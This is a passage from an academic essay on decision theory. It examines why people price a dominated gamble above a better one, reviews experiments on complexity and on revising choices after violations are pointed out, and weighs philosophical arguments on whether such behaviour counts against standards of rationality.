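| G0 | .95 × $16 = $15.20 | .05 × $80 = $4.00 | .58 |

G0 is harder than G24 to compare with $80, because its low prize is further from $80. It is also more dissimilar than G24 to every other sum between $24 and $96. Both gambles are worth much more than the middle of the range, so the difficulty should lower the price of G0 more than the price of G24. People would then respect dominance more clearly than they would without the difficulty.

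A complexity account could still work if gambles are hard to price because of the number of amounts to combine, rather than the trade-off between them. This is close to Mellers and colleagues' suggestion that people price G0 with one multiplication, but start from an even chance of $96 and $24 when they price G24. Only G24's price would then move towards the middle. However, it is hard to predict when people will treat a gamble as complicated. Shubatt and Yang's measure gives a precise prediction, but it is wrong for this pair.

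Their measure also doesn't account for how an experimenter presents a choice. It classes Birnbaum's three-branch choices as the easiest possible because one gamble dominates the other. Yet people chose the dominated gamble 64% of the time, and only 12% of the time when Birnbaum split the same gambles into matching branches, which made the dominance easier to see.

### Pricing a gamble without risk

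If people misprice gambles because pricing is difficult, they should make similar mistakes when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by describing each gamble as 100 boxes of money. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 each and 10 might contain nothing. In the risky version, a person received the contents of one box at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

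The same people valued 12 gambles and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of alternatives, usually sure sums. For the gambles, they showed what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. They overvalued small chances of winning $25 and undervalued large ones, and they also responded too little to the difference between small and large chances of a loss. The pattern was about 97% as strong for the mirrors. People who showed a stronger pattern for gambles also tended to show a stronger one for mirrors, with a correlation of .62 in a measure that also included their aversion to losses.

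Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake in evaluating something complicated. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, which suggests that the arithmetic was not the main problem. Having people report their valuations by bidding instead of choosing on a list had about four times the effect of removing the risk. Oprea doubts that people's valuations reliably show their preferences about risk, but does not deny that they have such preferences.

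Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the subjects made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the others, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near its true value, while the median valuations of gambles still followed the fourfold pattern. About 21% of all subjects also obviously violated dominance, for example by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among Oprea's subjects who made no comprehension mistakes, the figure was 12.4%.

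Simonsohn's most important point is that careless answers can look like a bias. The correct value for a mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale. If four-fifths of people give that answer and the rest pick amounts at random between $0 and $25, the average is $4.50. For a 90% chance, the same mixture lowers the average from $22.50 to $20.50. People then seem, on average, to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although nobody consistently does either. The errors are asymmetric because there is more room for error on one side of the correct answer than on the other.

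Careless answers could also explain the correlation between gambles and mirrors, since someone who is careless in one task will probably be careless in the other. Banki and his colleagues make this argument in the revised abstract they posted under the heading *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, makes two main points about the data. First, the result for people who made no comprehension mistakes depends on using the median. Their average valuations of mirrors still differ from the true values in the direction of the fourfold pattern, and their valuations of mirrors and gambles remain about as strongly correlated. Second, the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, so they came with feedback and unlimited attempts. The rate of mistakes about how mirrors pay fell by more than half during the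 questions, so an early mistake does not show that someone was still confused when the experiment began.

The second point convincingly answers the charge that most people mistook mirrors for gambles. If they had, people who made more mistakes on the questions should have made larger errors only on mirrors, but they also showed larger deviations on gambles. The reply deals less well with careless answers, which would affect both tasks. Oprea notes that about 75% of the deviations from expected value are in the direction of the fourfold pattern or of aversion to losses. But someone who picks amounts between $0 and $25 at random will overvalue a 10% chance of $25, and undervalue a 90% chance, nine times in ten. They will overvalue a 25% chance, and undervalue a 75% chance, three times in four. So 83% of their errors will be in the direction of the fourfold pattern, even though they have no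 bias.

Direct choice would avoid this problem, because someone who chooses at random between a gamble and a sure sum takes each half the time. The results so far conflict. Oprea reports that Ferdinand Vieider found almost no difference between choices with gambles and those with mirrors. Simonsohn describes an experiment in which Wu found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the gambles were real, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

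### Does a mistake count against prospect theory?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the fourfold pattern without risk but rejects the conclusion, drawn by many readers, that they therefore lack the attitudes to risk that prospect theory describes. People who evaluate gambles and mirrors in the same way may have those attitudes to risk and similar attitudes to other things. Kahneman and Tversky said in 1979 that the departures from expected utility led to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based their theory partly on how people perceive changes in brightness, loudness and temperature.

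Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, so a mistake cannot be a preference. Wakker follows the more common use in economics, in which people's choices can reveal irrational preferences. On Wakker's view, complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do, but does not replace the claim that they weight them.

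The same distinction applies to Birnbaum's configural-weight theory. Its claim that people give zero too little weight compared with other low prizes describes a regularity in their prices. A shortcut that leaves zero out of the calculation might cause that regularity. Evidence for the shortcut would support the theory as a description of prices, but would give people less reason to defend those prices as an expression of what they want.

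Oprea's gambles did not include a pair like G24 and G0, but a version of that pair with boxes would be a useful test. Suppose 95 of 100 boxes contain $96 each. The average is $92.40 if the other five contain $24 each and $91.20 if they are empty. People who understood that they would receive the average, but still priced the set with empty boxes higher, would be making a mistake that had nothing to do with risk.

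### Random error and a bias towards G0

The careless answers that complicate Oprea's results do not explain why people price G0 above G24. Someone who picks a price at random from the same scale for both gambles is equally likely to price either one higher. Someone who picks a price at random between each gamble's lowest and highest prize will, on average, price G24, the better gamble, at $60 and G0 at $48. Careless answers like these can add violations, but they should not make violations more common than correct rankings.

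Average prices provide a further check, because random errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a price tend to cancel out. In Birnbaum and colleagues' original experiment, the average price was higher for the worse gamble in all nine comparisons where the chance of $96 was at least .8. That suggests a systematic bias in how people price gambles, in addition to random error. The 53 students may still have differed greatly, since a few people with a large bias can change an average.

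Asking the same people to price the same gambles several times would show how many have the bias. Suppose each price has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $10. The table compares someone who tends to price G0 $6 above G24 with someone who tends to price G24 $1.20 above G0.

| Tendency | Violates dominance with one price for each gamble | With the average of four prices for each |
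|---|---|---|
| Prices G0 $6 higher | 66% | 80% |
| Prices G24 $1.20 higher | 47% | 43% |

With only one price for each gamble, it is hard to tell a person whose prices are biased from one whose prices are just noisy. If each person prices every gamble several times, the biased person's average prices violate dominance more often than their single prices do, and the noisy person's average prices violate it less often.

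The bias towards G0 does not seem to be fixed. When Mellers and colleagues used only 20 gambles, more people respected dominance than violated it. The shorter task may also have reduced random error, but if everyone had kept the same bias, less random error would have led to more violations, not fewer. Unless these people were unusual, the bias must have been weaker or less common with fewer gambles to price.

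## What people say when shown their violations

Asking people to price the same gambles many times could show whether they have a steady bias towards G0, but not whether they approve of it. Finding that out requires showing them what they did. Leonard Savage had this experience in 1952, when Maurice Allais gave him some hypothetical choices at a conference in Paris. Savage's answers violated the sure-thing principle, part of his own theory. He thought it over, changed his answers and later wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

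In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a general test of this kind. An experimenter explains a requirement to people and shows them how their choices violate it. The violation counts as irrational by their own standards if they then change their choices, but not if they keep them. Rationality in this sense is subjective, so the same pair of choices could be a mistake for Savage and not for Allais. Gilboa recognised the odd consequence that someone who keeps a choice only because they did not understand the explanation also counts as rational. This matters for dominance, which can be hard to see.

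### Arguing with people about their choices

In a similar study in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices likely to lead them to violate several requirements, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. They were generally willing to correct violations of transitivity, but it is hard to know how much they were deferring to his expertise.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a more balanced test in 1974. People who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for it, and people who had respected it read Allais's argument against it. Few of the 29 subjects changed their choices, which were hypothetical, and violating the principle remained the most common response.

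Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment in 2024 with 147 people and real money.

| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched to the choices it defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the principle | Savage's, for the principle | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Respected the principle | Allais's, against it | 87 | 31 (36%) |

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but more people read Allais's, so the number who violated the principle hardly changed, from 60 to 61. At first, people violated it in both possible directions about equally often, but after the arguments, 50 of the 61 violators made the choices that Allais had defended.

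These results suggest that many people had no firm view and found whichever argument they read fairly convincing. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was a mistake. If it were proof, 31 people would have been mistaken to respect the sure-thing principle. Dominance may be different, since it is hard to imagine a persuasive argument for taking G0 over G24.

### Choosing rules before choosing gambles

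Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce the experimenter's influence by confronting people with rules they had picked themselves. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first looked at 18 rules, each shown as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes from $0 to $30. Under the transitivity rule, for example, if a subject chose black over grey and grey over white, the experimenters would choose black over white for them. Subjects decided whether to let each rule choose for them or choose themselves. One randomly drawn decision determined their pay, so adopting a bad rule could cost them money.

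Six of the rules were standard requirements:

- stochastic dominance
- transitivity
- independence
- branch independence, a weaker form of independence in which only the shared part of two gambles changes
- consistency, which means making the same choice when the same pair comes up again
- independence of irrelevant alternatives, on which someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B

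Another six, the control rules, reversed the conclusions of the first six. Under the control rule for transitivity, a person would choose white over black. The remaining six were meaningless and helped disguise the purpose of the experiment. People adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything.

In the second stage, people made 33 choices between gambles, most of them modelled on earlier experiments that had produced violations. Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. They violated a rule 30% of the time when they had adopted it and 24% of the time when they had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

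In the third stage, the experimenters showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and explained the conflict in writing. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
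| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, people made some other change, such as switching to choices that still violated the rule. When people resolved a conflict by either revising their choices or giving up the rule, they kept the rule 79% of the time if it was a standard rule and 36% of the time if it was a control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard rules are mistakes by people's own standards, though they do not claim that all are.

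Dominance fits that conclusion worst. Ninety percent of people adopted it, more than any other rule, but 85% of those people violated it at least once, and they corrected only 29% of their violations. Across the other five standard rules, people corrected 59% of violations and dropped the rule after only 7%. Dominance accounted for 41 of the 59 times that someone dropped a standard rule and kept their choices.

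### Why people kept the dominated gambles

These figures could mean that people like dominance in the abstract and reject it in practice. But the gambles suggest a simpler explanation. All four pairs followed Birnbaum's method of splitting branches, which hides the dominance. This is one of them:

| | Branches |
|---|---|
| Better gamble | 90%: $19; 5%: $3; 5%: $2 |
| Worse gamble | 85%: $19; 5%: $16; 10%: $2 |

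Matching the branches of the two gambles, as Birnbaum did, prevents most such violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck's explanation had a much smaller effect. People who had adopted the dominance rule chose the worse gamble about 49% of the time at first and about 35% after revising. Since the explanation removed fewer than a third of the violations, many people probably still couldn't see that one gamble dominated the other after reading it.

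They also had little to gain from working it out. According to the payoffs in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, taking the worse gamble cost between 5 cents and $1.36 on average, depending on the pair of gambles, and any one decision was unlikely to count for payment. But the size of the loss made no obvious difference to how often people corrected their violations. They corrected 20 of 59 in the pair where the mistake cost 5 cents and 8 of 32 in the pair where it cost $1.36.

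Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a version in which people had to pay $1 to drop a rule and choose for themselves. After violating dominance, people dropped the rule only 7% of the time, compared with 21% in the main experiment. They corrected their choices 30% of the time, almost the same as before, and left the conflict alone 62% of the time. We would expect this if people saw only about 30% of their violations as mistakes, even after the explanation. Fatigue may also have led people to leave conflicts alone, because they did so 33% of the time at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

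### Are some requirements more compelling than others?

Other researchers have often cited Nielsen and Rehbeck's results as evidence about violations in general. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They calculated the share of violations each person corrected and compared each standard rule with its control. For transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, people corrected violations of the standard rule significantly more often than violations of the control. There was no significant difference in this direction for dominance or the other three rules.

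This is a fair objection to combining the six rules, but it does not show that people approve of violating dominance. The comparison for dominance relies on only 16 violations of its control rule, which was to take the worse gamble. In 7 of these, people gave up a better gamble to comply with this absurd rule. Some people will change their choices to fit any rule they have adopted, but 16 cases are too few for a useful comparison. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency and never dropped that rule, but consistency also failed the test because its control rule had only 7 violations.

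Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules and fail to recognise violations of complex ones. This would explain the results for dominance even if nobody rejects it. They also ran an online experiment with 451 people, but it tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had violated the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control rule. The difference is reliable, but people in the original laboratory experiment had corrected 71%. The online subjects were probably less attentive or more confused, since 51% of them adopted the control rule.

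An online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck raises further doubt about what revisions mean. They gave 500 people the independence rule, its opposite as a control, and a short test of reflective thinking. People corrected 31% of their violations of each rule. Those who scored below average on the test were more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) than to drop the rule (17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If people changed their choices because they had come to understand the rule, we would expect the more reflective people to do so more often. Some of the less reflective people may have deferred to the rule because they found the choice hard.

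### What if people never wanted the rule?

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only when they had adopted a rule and then violated it. Humphrey and Kruse object that this leaves out people who never wanted the rule, who are the most likely to be violating it on purpose. Other critics think the absurd control rules made the standard ones look better than they would have alone.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to meet these objections. They dropped the control rules, called the remaining four rules "choice assistants", and let people revise everything, whether or not there was a conflict. They also showed what each gamble would pay on every possible draw, so that people could consider regret. One of the two dominance problems used options A and B from the earlier discussion of regret, with prizes in euros.

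The experimenters called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making choices that followed it. They called it intentional if the person ended up not accepting the rule and still violating it. The table counts each of the 237 people once for each rule they clearly violated, either by mistake or intentionally.

| Rule | Mistakes | Intentional violations | Share intentional |
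|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 41 | 34 | 45% |
| Transitivity | 11 | 30 | 73% |
| Consistency | 15 | 45 | 75% |
| Branch independence | 6 | 58 | 91% |
| All four | 73 | 167 | 70% |

Dominance is the only rule for which mistakes outnumber intentional violations, though a difference this small could be chance. Another 49 people violated dominance but fit neither description. For example, some corrected their choices without wanting to follow the rule, and others kept both the rule and the choices that violated it.

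The word "intentional" may be too strong. Declining an assistant means only that a person would rather choose for themselves, perhaps because they expect to follow the rule anyway. Someone who declines the dominance rule, picks a dominated gamble without noticing and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator, because a violation counts as a mistake only if the person then changes something. Of the 167 intentional violations, about 118 came from people who had never adopted the rule. In the other 49 cases, people adopted the rule and then dropped it, which is better evidence that they had considered and rejected it.

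Like Nielsen and Rehbeck, Herweg and colleagues also looked separately at people who had adopted each rule at the start. They report that only 12.8% of this group's clear dominance violations were intentional, but their other results imply a share of at least 23%. Only 22 people violated dominance after declining the rule, so at least 12 of the 34 intentional violators must have adopted it first. Mistakes could still be a clear majority in this group, but a smaller one than the paper reports.

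A further 112 people saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, and none of them violated dominance. For the pair with options A and B, this is easy to understand:

| | €30 | €9 | €0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| Option B | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The list makes it obvious that A is better, but it also hides what a person would miss by choosing A. So the change in display doesn't tell us whether the 34 people in the main experiment wanted to avoid regret or found the dominance hard to see. Neither explanation implies that they wanted worse odds. If they had, some people should have chosen B from the list too.

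### Other ways to detect a mistake

Asking people to reconsider is one way to look for mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three others in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Kirby Nielsen, who wrote the 2022 study with Rehbeck, also worked on this one. The researchers call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but unlimited ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. An improvable choice can still be sensible. Someone who prices a hundred gambles may reasonably ignore the zeros to save time, even though a more careful person with the same aims would set better prices.

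The experiments were about people's caution with small sums, not about dominance. People chose, for example, between a sure $23 and an 80% chance of $30. In half of the choices the sure sum was $1 more than the gamble's expected value, and in the other half it was $1 less. Someone who cared only about expected value would take the sure sum half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time. The question was whether this caution was a mistake.

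| Method | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to state the prizes and probabilities | People took the sure sum 75% of the time when they answered correctly and 67% when they did not | Caution is not a mistake |
| Ask people how confident they are in their choice | People chose the safer option 78% of the time when their confidence was at least 50 out of 100, and 43% when it was lower | Taking the risk is the mistake |
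| Look for the same pattern in choices without risk | People took the sure sum 76% of the time with risk, and the matching option 64% of the time without it | Caution is a mistake |

Each method has a weakness that helps explain the disagreement. In the choices without risk, where one option was worth more, the first method missed about a quarter of the wrong answers because people could describe both options correctly and still pick the smaller amount. The second method depends on low confidence meaning doubt about having chosen well. But when people explained their low confidence in risky choices, the most common reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. Their main reasons suggested that they might have decided badly only 22% of the time.

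Oprea's experiment with boxes of money used the third method. Bernheim and colleagues found that the pattern in riskless choices became much weaker when they emphasised that there was no risk, or looked only at people who had understood this. They concluded that the similarity between risky and riskless choices came mainly from people who mistook the riskless options for gambles.

The first method would probably miss the pricing violation too. Someone can know exactly what G24 and G0 pay, and with what probability, and still price G0 higher, because the error comes from how they combine the amounts. An economist could instead count every dominated choice or price as a mistake. This works well for practical purposes, but it assumes the requirement is correct, so the count can't be evidence that people accept it.

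### Letting people revise their prices

All of these experiments on revision used choices. The evidence for prices comes from Mellers and colleagues, who confronted a small group of paid subjects with their violations. Only one subject defended the higher price for the worse gamble. This was an informal conversation with an experimenter, without control rules or any reward for an honest answer.

There is still reason to expect people to correct their prices more readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects corrected their choices. Those subjects saw both gambles when they chose the worse one, so seeing the pair again gave them little help. People who price G0 above G24 have usually not compared the two, and nearly everyone who does compare them picks G24. The low rate of correction for dominance in the choice experiments is therefore weak evidence about whether people would stand by their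 prices.

Revised prices could also be more informative than revised choices. Someone who chose the worse of two gambles can correct the choice only by switching to the other. Someone who priced G24 at $74 and G0 at $80 can raise the first price, lower the second or do both. If most people raised the price of G24, that would suggest the $24 had distracted them from the large chance of $96. If most lowered the price of G0, that would suggest they had neglected the chance of winning nothing.

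People who correct one pair of prices might just be tidying up an embarrassing result, so the correction would not show that they had accepted the general rule. A better test would have them price new gambles afterwards, again one at a time, to see whether they repeated the error. It would also have them review pairs they had priced correctly, as Herweg and colleagues did with choices, so that being asked to look again would not suggest a mistake.

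## Whether behaviour can count against a standard of rationality

Suppose many people in an experiment like this understood both gambles and still stood by a higher price for G0. We would learn about their preferences, but we would need a further step to show that rationality does not require respect for dominance.

1. Many people price G0 above G24.
2. People who price G0 above G24 prefer G0 to G24.
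3. If many people have a preference, it is rational to have it.
4. So it is rational to prefer G0 to G24.

The experiments support premise 1, at least for people who price dozens of gambles one at a time. Premise 2 is doubtful, because almost nobody chose G0 over G24. But the conclusion depends most on premise 3, the only premise about what is rational. As it stands, premise 3 is false, since many people make the same mistakes in arithmetic. A more plausible premise is that a preference is rational if many people would keep it after they understood it and thought it over. Premises 1 and 2 would then have to be about considered preferences too, and there is much less evidence for those versions.

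Accusing people of irrationality also requires several premises. In *From is to ought, and back*, Crupi and Girotto (2014) argue that such a charge can go wrong in four places. They were writing about experiments on reasoning, but their list also fits the experiments on gambles and prices.

| What may be wrong with the charge | Example |
|---|---|
| Rationality does not require what the standard says | It is reasonable to prefer G0 |
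| People were responding to a different problem | Someone who pays to open a locked box doubts that it contains a $50 card |
| Their answer meant something else | A low price for a lottery was an opening bid |
| Their answer does not conflict with the standard | G24 and G0 have separate spinners, so preferring G0 does not violate statewise dominance |

Only the problem in the first row would count against the standard itself. Crupi and Girotto look at three long disputes about supposed errors in reasoning and find that hardly any of the disagreement was about the standard.

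### "Is" and "ought"

A quick reply to the argument from violations is that claims about how people choose never imply a claim about how they ought to choose, a point philosophers trace to David Hume. The economist Richard Thaler made a similar point about decision theory in 1991, remarking that frequent violations of the axioms of rational choice do not necessarily imply criticism of the axioms as an ideal (quoted in Małecka, 2019, *The normative decision theory in economics*).

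The reply is correct that premises 1 and 2 do not imply the conclusion by themselves. But it leaves open whether some version of premise 3 is true, and whether behaviour could be evidence about rationality without proving anything. The case for dominance starts from the statewise principle, which people accept because it seems right when they think about examples. If judgments about examples can support a requirement, contrary judgments should be able to weaken the case for it.

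Małecka also finds a gap in the defence of expected utility theory. The theory's axioms may explain what it means to be rational, but a definition of rationality gives no one a reason to be rational, just as a definition of a sonnet gives poets no reason to write one. This gap is easy to close for G24 and G0, because a person who wants more money has a reason to take G24, whether or not we call the choice rational.

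### Do standards of reasoning depend on intuition?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed an account of how judgments support standards of reasoning. Stich (1985) sets out and criticises this account in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* Cohen began with intuitions, by which he meant people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge a particular piece of reasoning right or wrong. He took a theory of good reasoning to be the simplest set of principles that fits all but a few of these intuitions. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

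A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, would fit principles to the same intuitions in the same way, and so would end up with the same principles. Cohen concluded that experiments could not show people's competence to be irrational. They could only show lapses of attention or memory, like slips of the tongue in a language people know perfectly well. Cohen wanted to defend ordinary people against psychologists, but his account also implies that the standards of rationality would have to change if people's competence were different.

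The implications for dominance depend on which responses count as intuitions. A direct choice between G0 and G24 is a judgment about which is better, but a price for G0 is not, and nearly everyone who chose between them picked G24. Birnbaum's three-branch gambles are a harder case because most people chose the worse gamble even when they could see both, though most did not when the branches matched. A principle that fitted both results would have to rank gambles by how their prizes are listed. It is simpler to keep dominance and treat choices of the worse gamble as lapses.

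Stich's main objection is that people may differ in their competence, as they do in their languages and dialects. Cohen's method would then produce several conflicting standards. We could say that each person's standard is right for that person, or that the majority's is right for everyone. But either way, if the person or the majority reasoned by a plainly bad principle, we would have to approve of that principle.

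Stich describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half covered, and asked which halves they would need to uncover to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left always went with a circle on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students got the answer right. Many people did not choose a card whose visible right half had no circle. When they uncovered its left half and found a circle, they agreed that this card made the rule false, but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. So the improved version of premise 3 is doubtful too, because people can stand by an answer after seeing what is wrong with it.

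Stich suggests relying on the considered judgments of experts. Many educated people at first find it counterintuitive that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but they learn to trust statisticians about it. Relying on experts works less well when they disagree, as they did about independence.

### Savage, Allais and Ellsberg

In the version of Allais's problem that Savage discussed in his 1954 book, people choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4.

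| | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage first chose gambles 1 and 4, then changed his mind and used columns like these to justify the change. The gambles in each pair differ only in the first two columns, and those columns are the same in both pairs, so a person who prefers gamble 1 should also prefer gamble 3.

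According to Savage, a person whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must give up the principle or change it. Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, considers this the best test of a standard of rationality to come out of the dispute, and compares it with two alternatives. One is to define rationality as obeying the axioms, but then no behaviour could count against them. The other, which Oskar Morgenstern suggested, is to call people irrational only if they have accepted the axioms and then violate them. That makes it possible to identify mistakes, but as Allais objected, it does not tell people which axioms to accept.

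Allais also objected to how Savage presented the problem. Gamble 1 is attractive because it pays the same in all three columns, and a person who compares the gambles column by column will miss this. Allais thought people should hear the theory behind his choices as well as the theory against them, and Slovic and Tversky later arranged this.

Allais proposed learning what is rational from people we already have reason to consider rational. To identify them, he used a minimal definition of rationality, which required people to have consistent aims, use suitable means to achieve them and respect stochastic dominance. Anyone who preferred G0 to G24 would therefore fail the definition, and their behaviour could not count against dominance. Guala asks why we should accept the dominance requirement. Allais's test cannot settle this, because it allows behaviour to count against independence but not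 against dominance.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, applied Savage's test to a new problem. Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Win | Lose | Lose |
| Black | Lose | Win | Lose |
| Red or yellow | Win | Lose | Win |
| Black or yellow | Lose | Win | Win |

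Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning. The two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. They do not violate statewise dominance, since each bet wins in some state where the other bet in its pair loses. Stochastic dominance doesn't apply unless the person assigns a probability to black.

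*Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* (Zappia, 2016) reports that the people Ellsberg asked included many decision theorists, and that Savage himself was among those who violated the principle. A considerable number of the violators kept their choices after thinking carefully about the theory. Ellsberg concluded that whether people accept an axiom on reflection is partly a factual question, so a proof that the axioms are consistent can't settle it. The answers he collected show that knowing the theory is not enough to make people agree with it, but we can't infer from them how common such dissent is, because he gathered them informally, at seminars and in conversation.

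According to Guala, experiments came to count against expected utility theory as an ideal only when people could explain why the choices that violated it might be reasonable. Without such an explanation, a defender could dismiss any violation as a mistake. Full mathematical alternatives took almost thirty years to arrive, and the best known, by the economist Mark Machina and by Quiggin, kept dominance. Guala thinks economists took less interest in the original prospect theory partly because its problems with dominance kept it from serving as a theory of rational choice. Theorists were already using dominance to decide which theories to accept, so its survival in later theories is not independent evidence for it.

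### Coherence as a condition for having preferences

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people could not have preferences at all without some coherence. He argued that we can work out what people believe and want from what they say and do only if we take them to be largely rational. He compared transitivity to a principle of measurement. If someone reported that a table was longer than a desk, the desk longer than a bed, and the bed longer than the table, we would doubt that they had measured length. Similarly, if a person's choices constantly formed cycles like this, we would doubt that they expressed preferences.

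Daniel Dennett defended the stronger view that describing someone as having beliefs and desires presupposes that they are fully rational. Stich replies that we describe people as having inconsistent beliefs all the time. The people who insisted that they had not needed to see the decisive card, for example, plainly had beliefs about it. Stich thinks we can make sense of people who are similar to us in the relevant ways, including people who make errors we can imagine making.

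Pricing G0 above G24 is clearly that kind of error, so the reply works against Dennett. It does not refute Davidson, who required only that people be coherent on the whole. People in the experiments rarely chose the worse gamble when the dominance was easy to see, and that is more than enough coherence to show that they wanted money. Davidson's view is therefore compatible with particular violations, though it does not excuse them. It does limit what an experiment could show, because if people regularly took the smaller of two sums, we would have more reason to say that they did not want money than that they preferred dominated options.

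### Three explanations of a pricing violation

Someone who prices G0 at $80 and G24 at $74 may prefer G24 but misstate what the gambles are worth to them. They may really prefer G0. Or they may have had no settled view of either gamble's worth until an experimenter asked.

Slovic and Lichtenstein came to favour the last explanation for many preference reversals. They thought people often construct a preference to answer a question, and that the question influences the preference they construct. Asking for a price draws people's attention to the sums of money, while asking for a choice draws it to the chances of winning. In 1990 Tversky and Thaler compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who holds that a pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it.

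| | Direct choice | Values under different methods | After comparing the gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers G24 but misstates the values | G24 | G24 is higher if the method avoids the error | Corrects the prices |
| Really prefers G0 | G0 | G0 is higher | Keeps the prices |
| Has no settled view | Depends on what the question brings to mind | Both values change with the method | Forms a view during the comparison |

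A real preference for G0 is the least likely explanation for most people, since so few chose it. The other two explanations are harder to decide between. If people misstated a fixed value, they must have done so in more than one way, because Birnbaum found the violation even when people chose between gambles and sums of money. In the same experiment, the values also shifted with the list of sums people saw, which makes it hard to believe that people were giving distorted reports of exact values they already had in mind.

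But people do not seem to construct all their preferences from scratch. To see that G24 is better than G0, a person only has to prefer $24 to nothing. Most plausibly, then, people have a settled preference for G24 over G0 but none between either gamble and $77. This explains why their valuations are so easy to influence, but not why the influence favours G0. The two gambles have the same top prize, so attention to large sums should raise both prices. We still need something like a low weight on zero to explain the difference.

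If people prefer G24 and misstate its value, their preferences do not violate dominance, and the prices are not evidence against the requirement. If they prefer G0, their preferences violate it. This violation would count against the requirement only if they also had a good reason for the preference, or at least kept it once they understood what it involved.

When someone's values are unsettled, a requirement on preferences may have nothing to apply to. Take the cycle of G24 over G0, G0 over $77, and $77 over G24. If the person forms each preference about money while answering a question and loses it afterwards, they never have all three preferences at once. Similarly, someone with no opinion about tomorrow's weather doesn't contradict themselves if they guess rain when asked at noon and sunshine when asked at one o'clock. The only requirement that the person with unsettled values clearly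 violates is completeness, which is itself in doubt.

That excuses people too easily if they will act on their answers. A trader needs them only to accept each offer when it comes, not to have all three preferences at once. Besides, a person who sets two prices ought to set them to fit what they already know, including that $24 is better than nothing. A pricing violation then breaks a rule for forming valuations, even if it breaks no rule about the preferences the person already had. But it gives us no reason to doubt that G24 is better.

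### Correcting preferences that a person may not have

The difference between misstated and unsettled values matters in welfare economics, which traditionally measures how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. When a person's choices conflict, an economist has to decide which ones to count. Many behavioural economists try to work out what the person would have preferred without errors of reasoning, and measure welfare by that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

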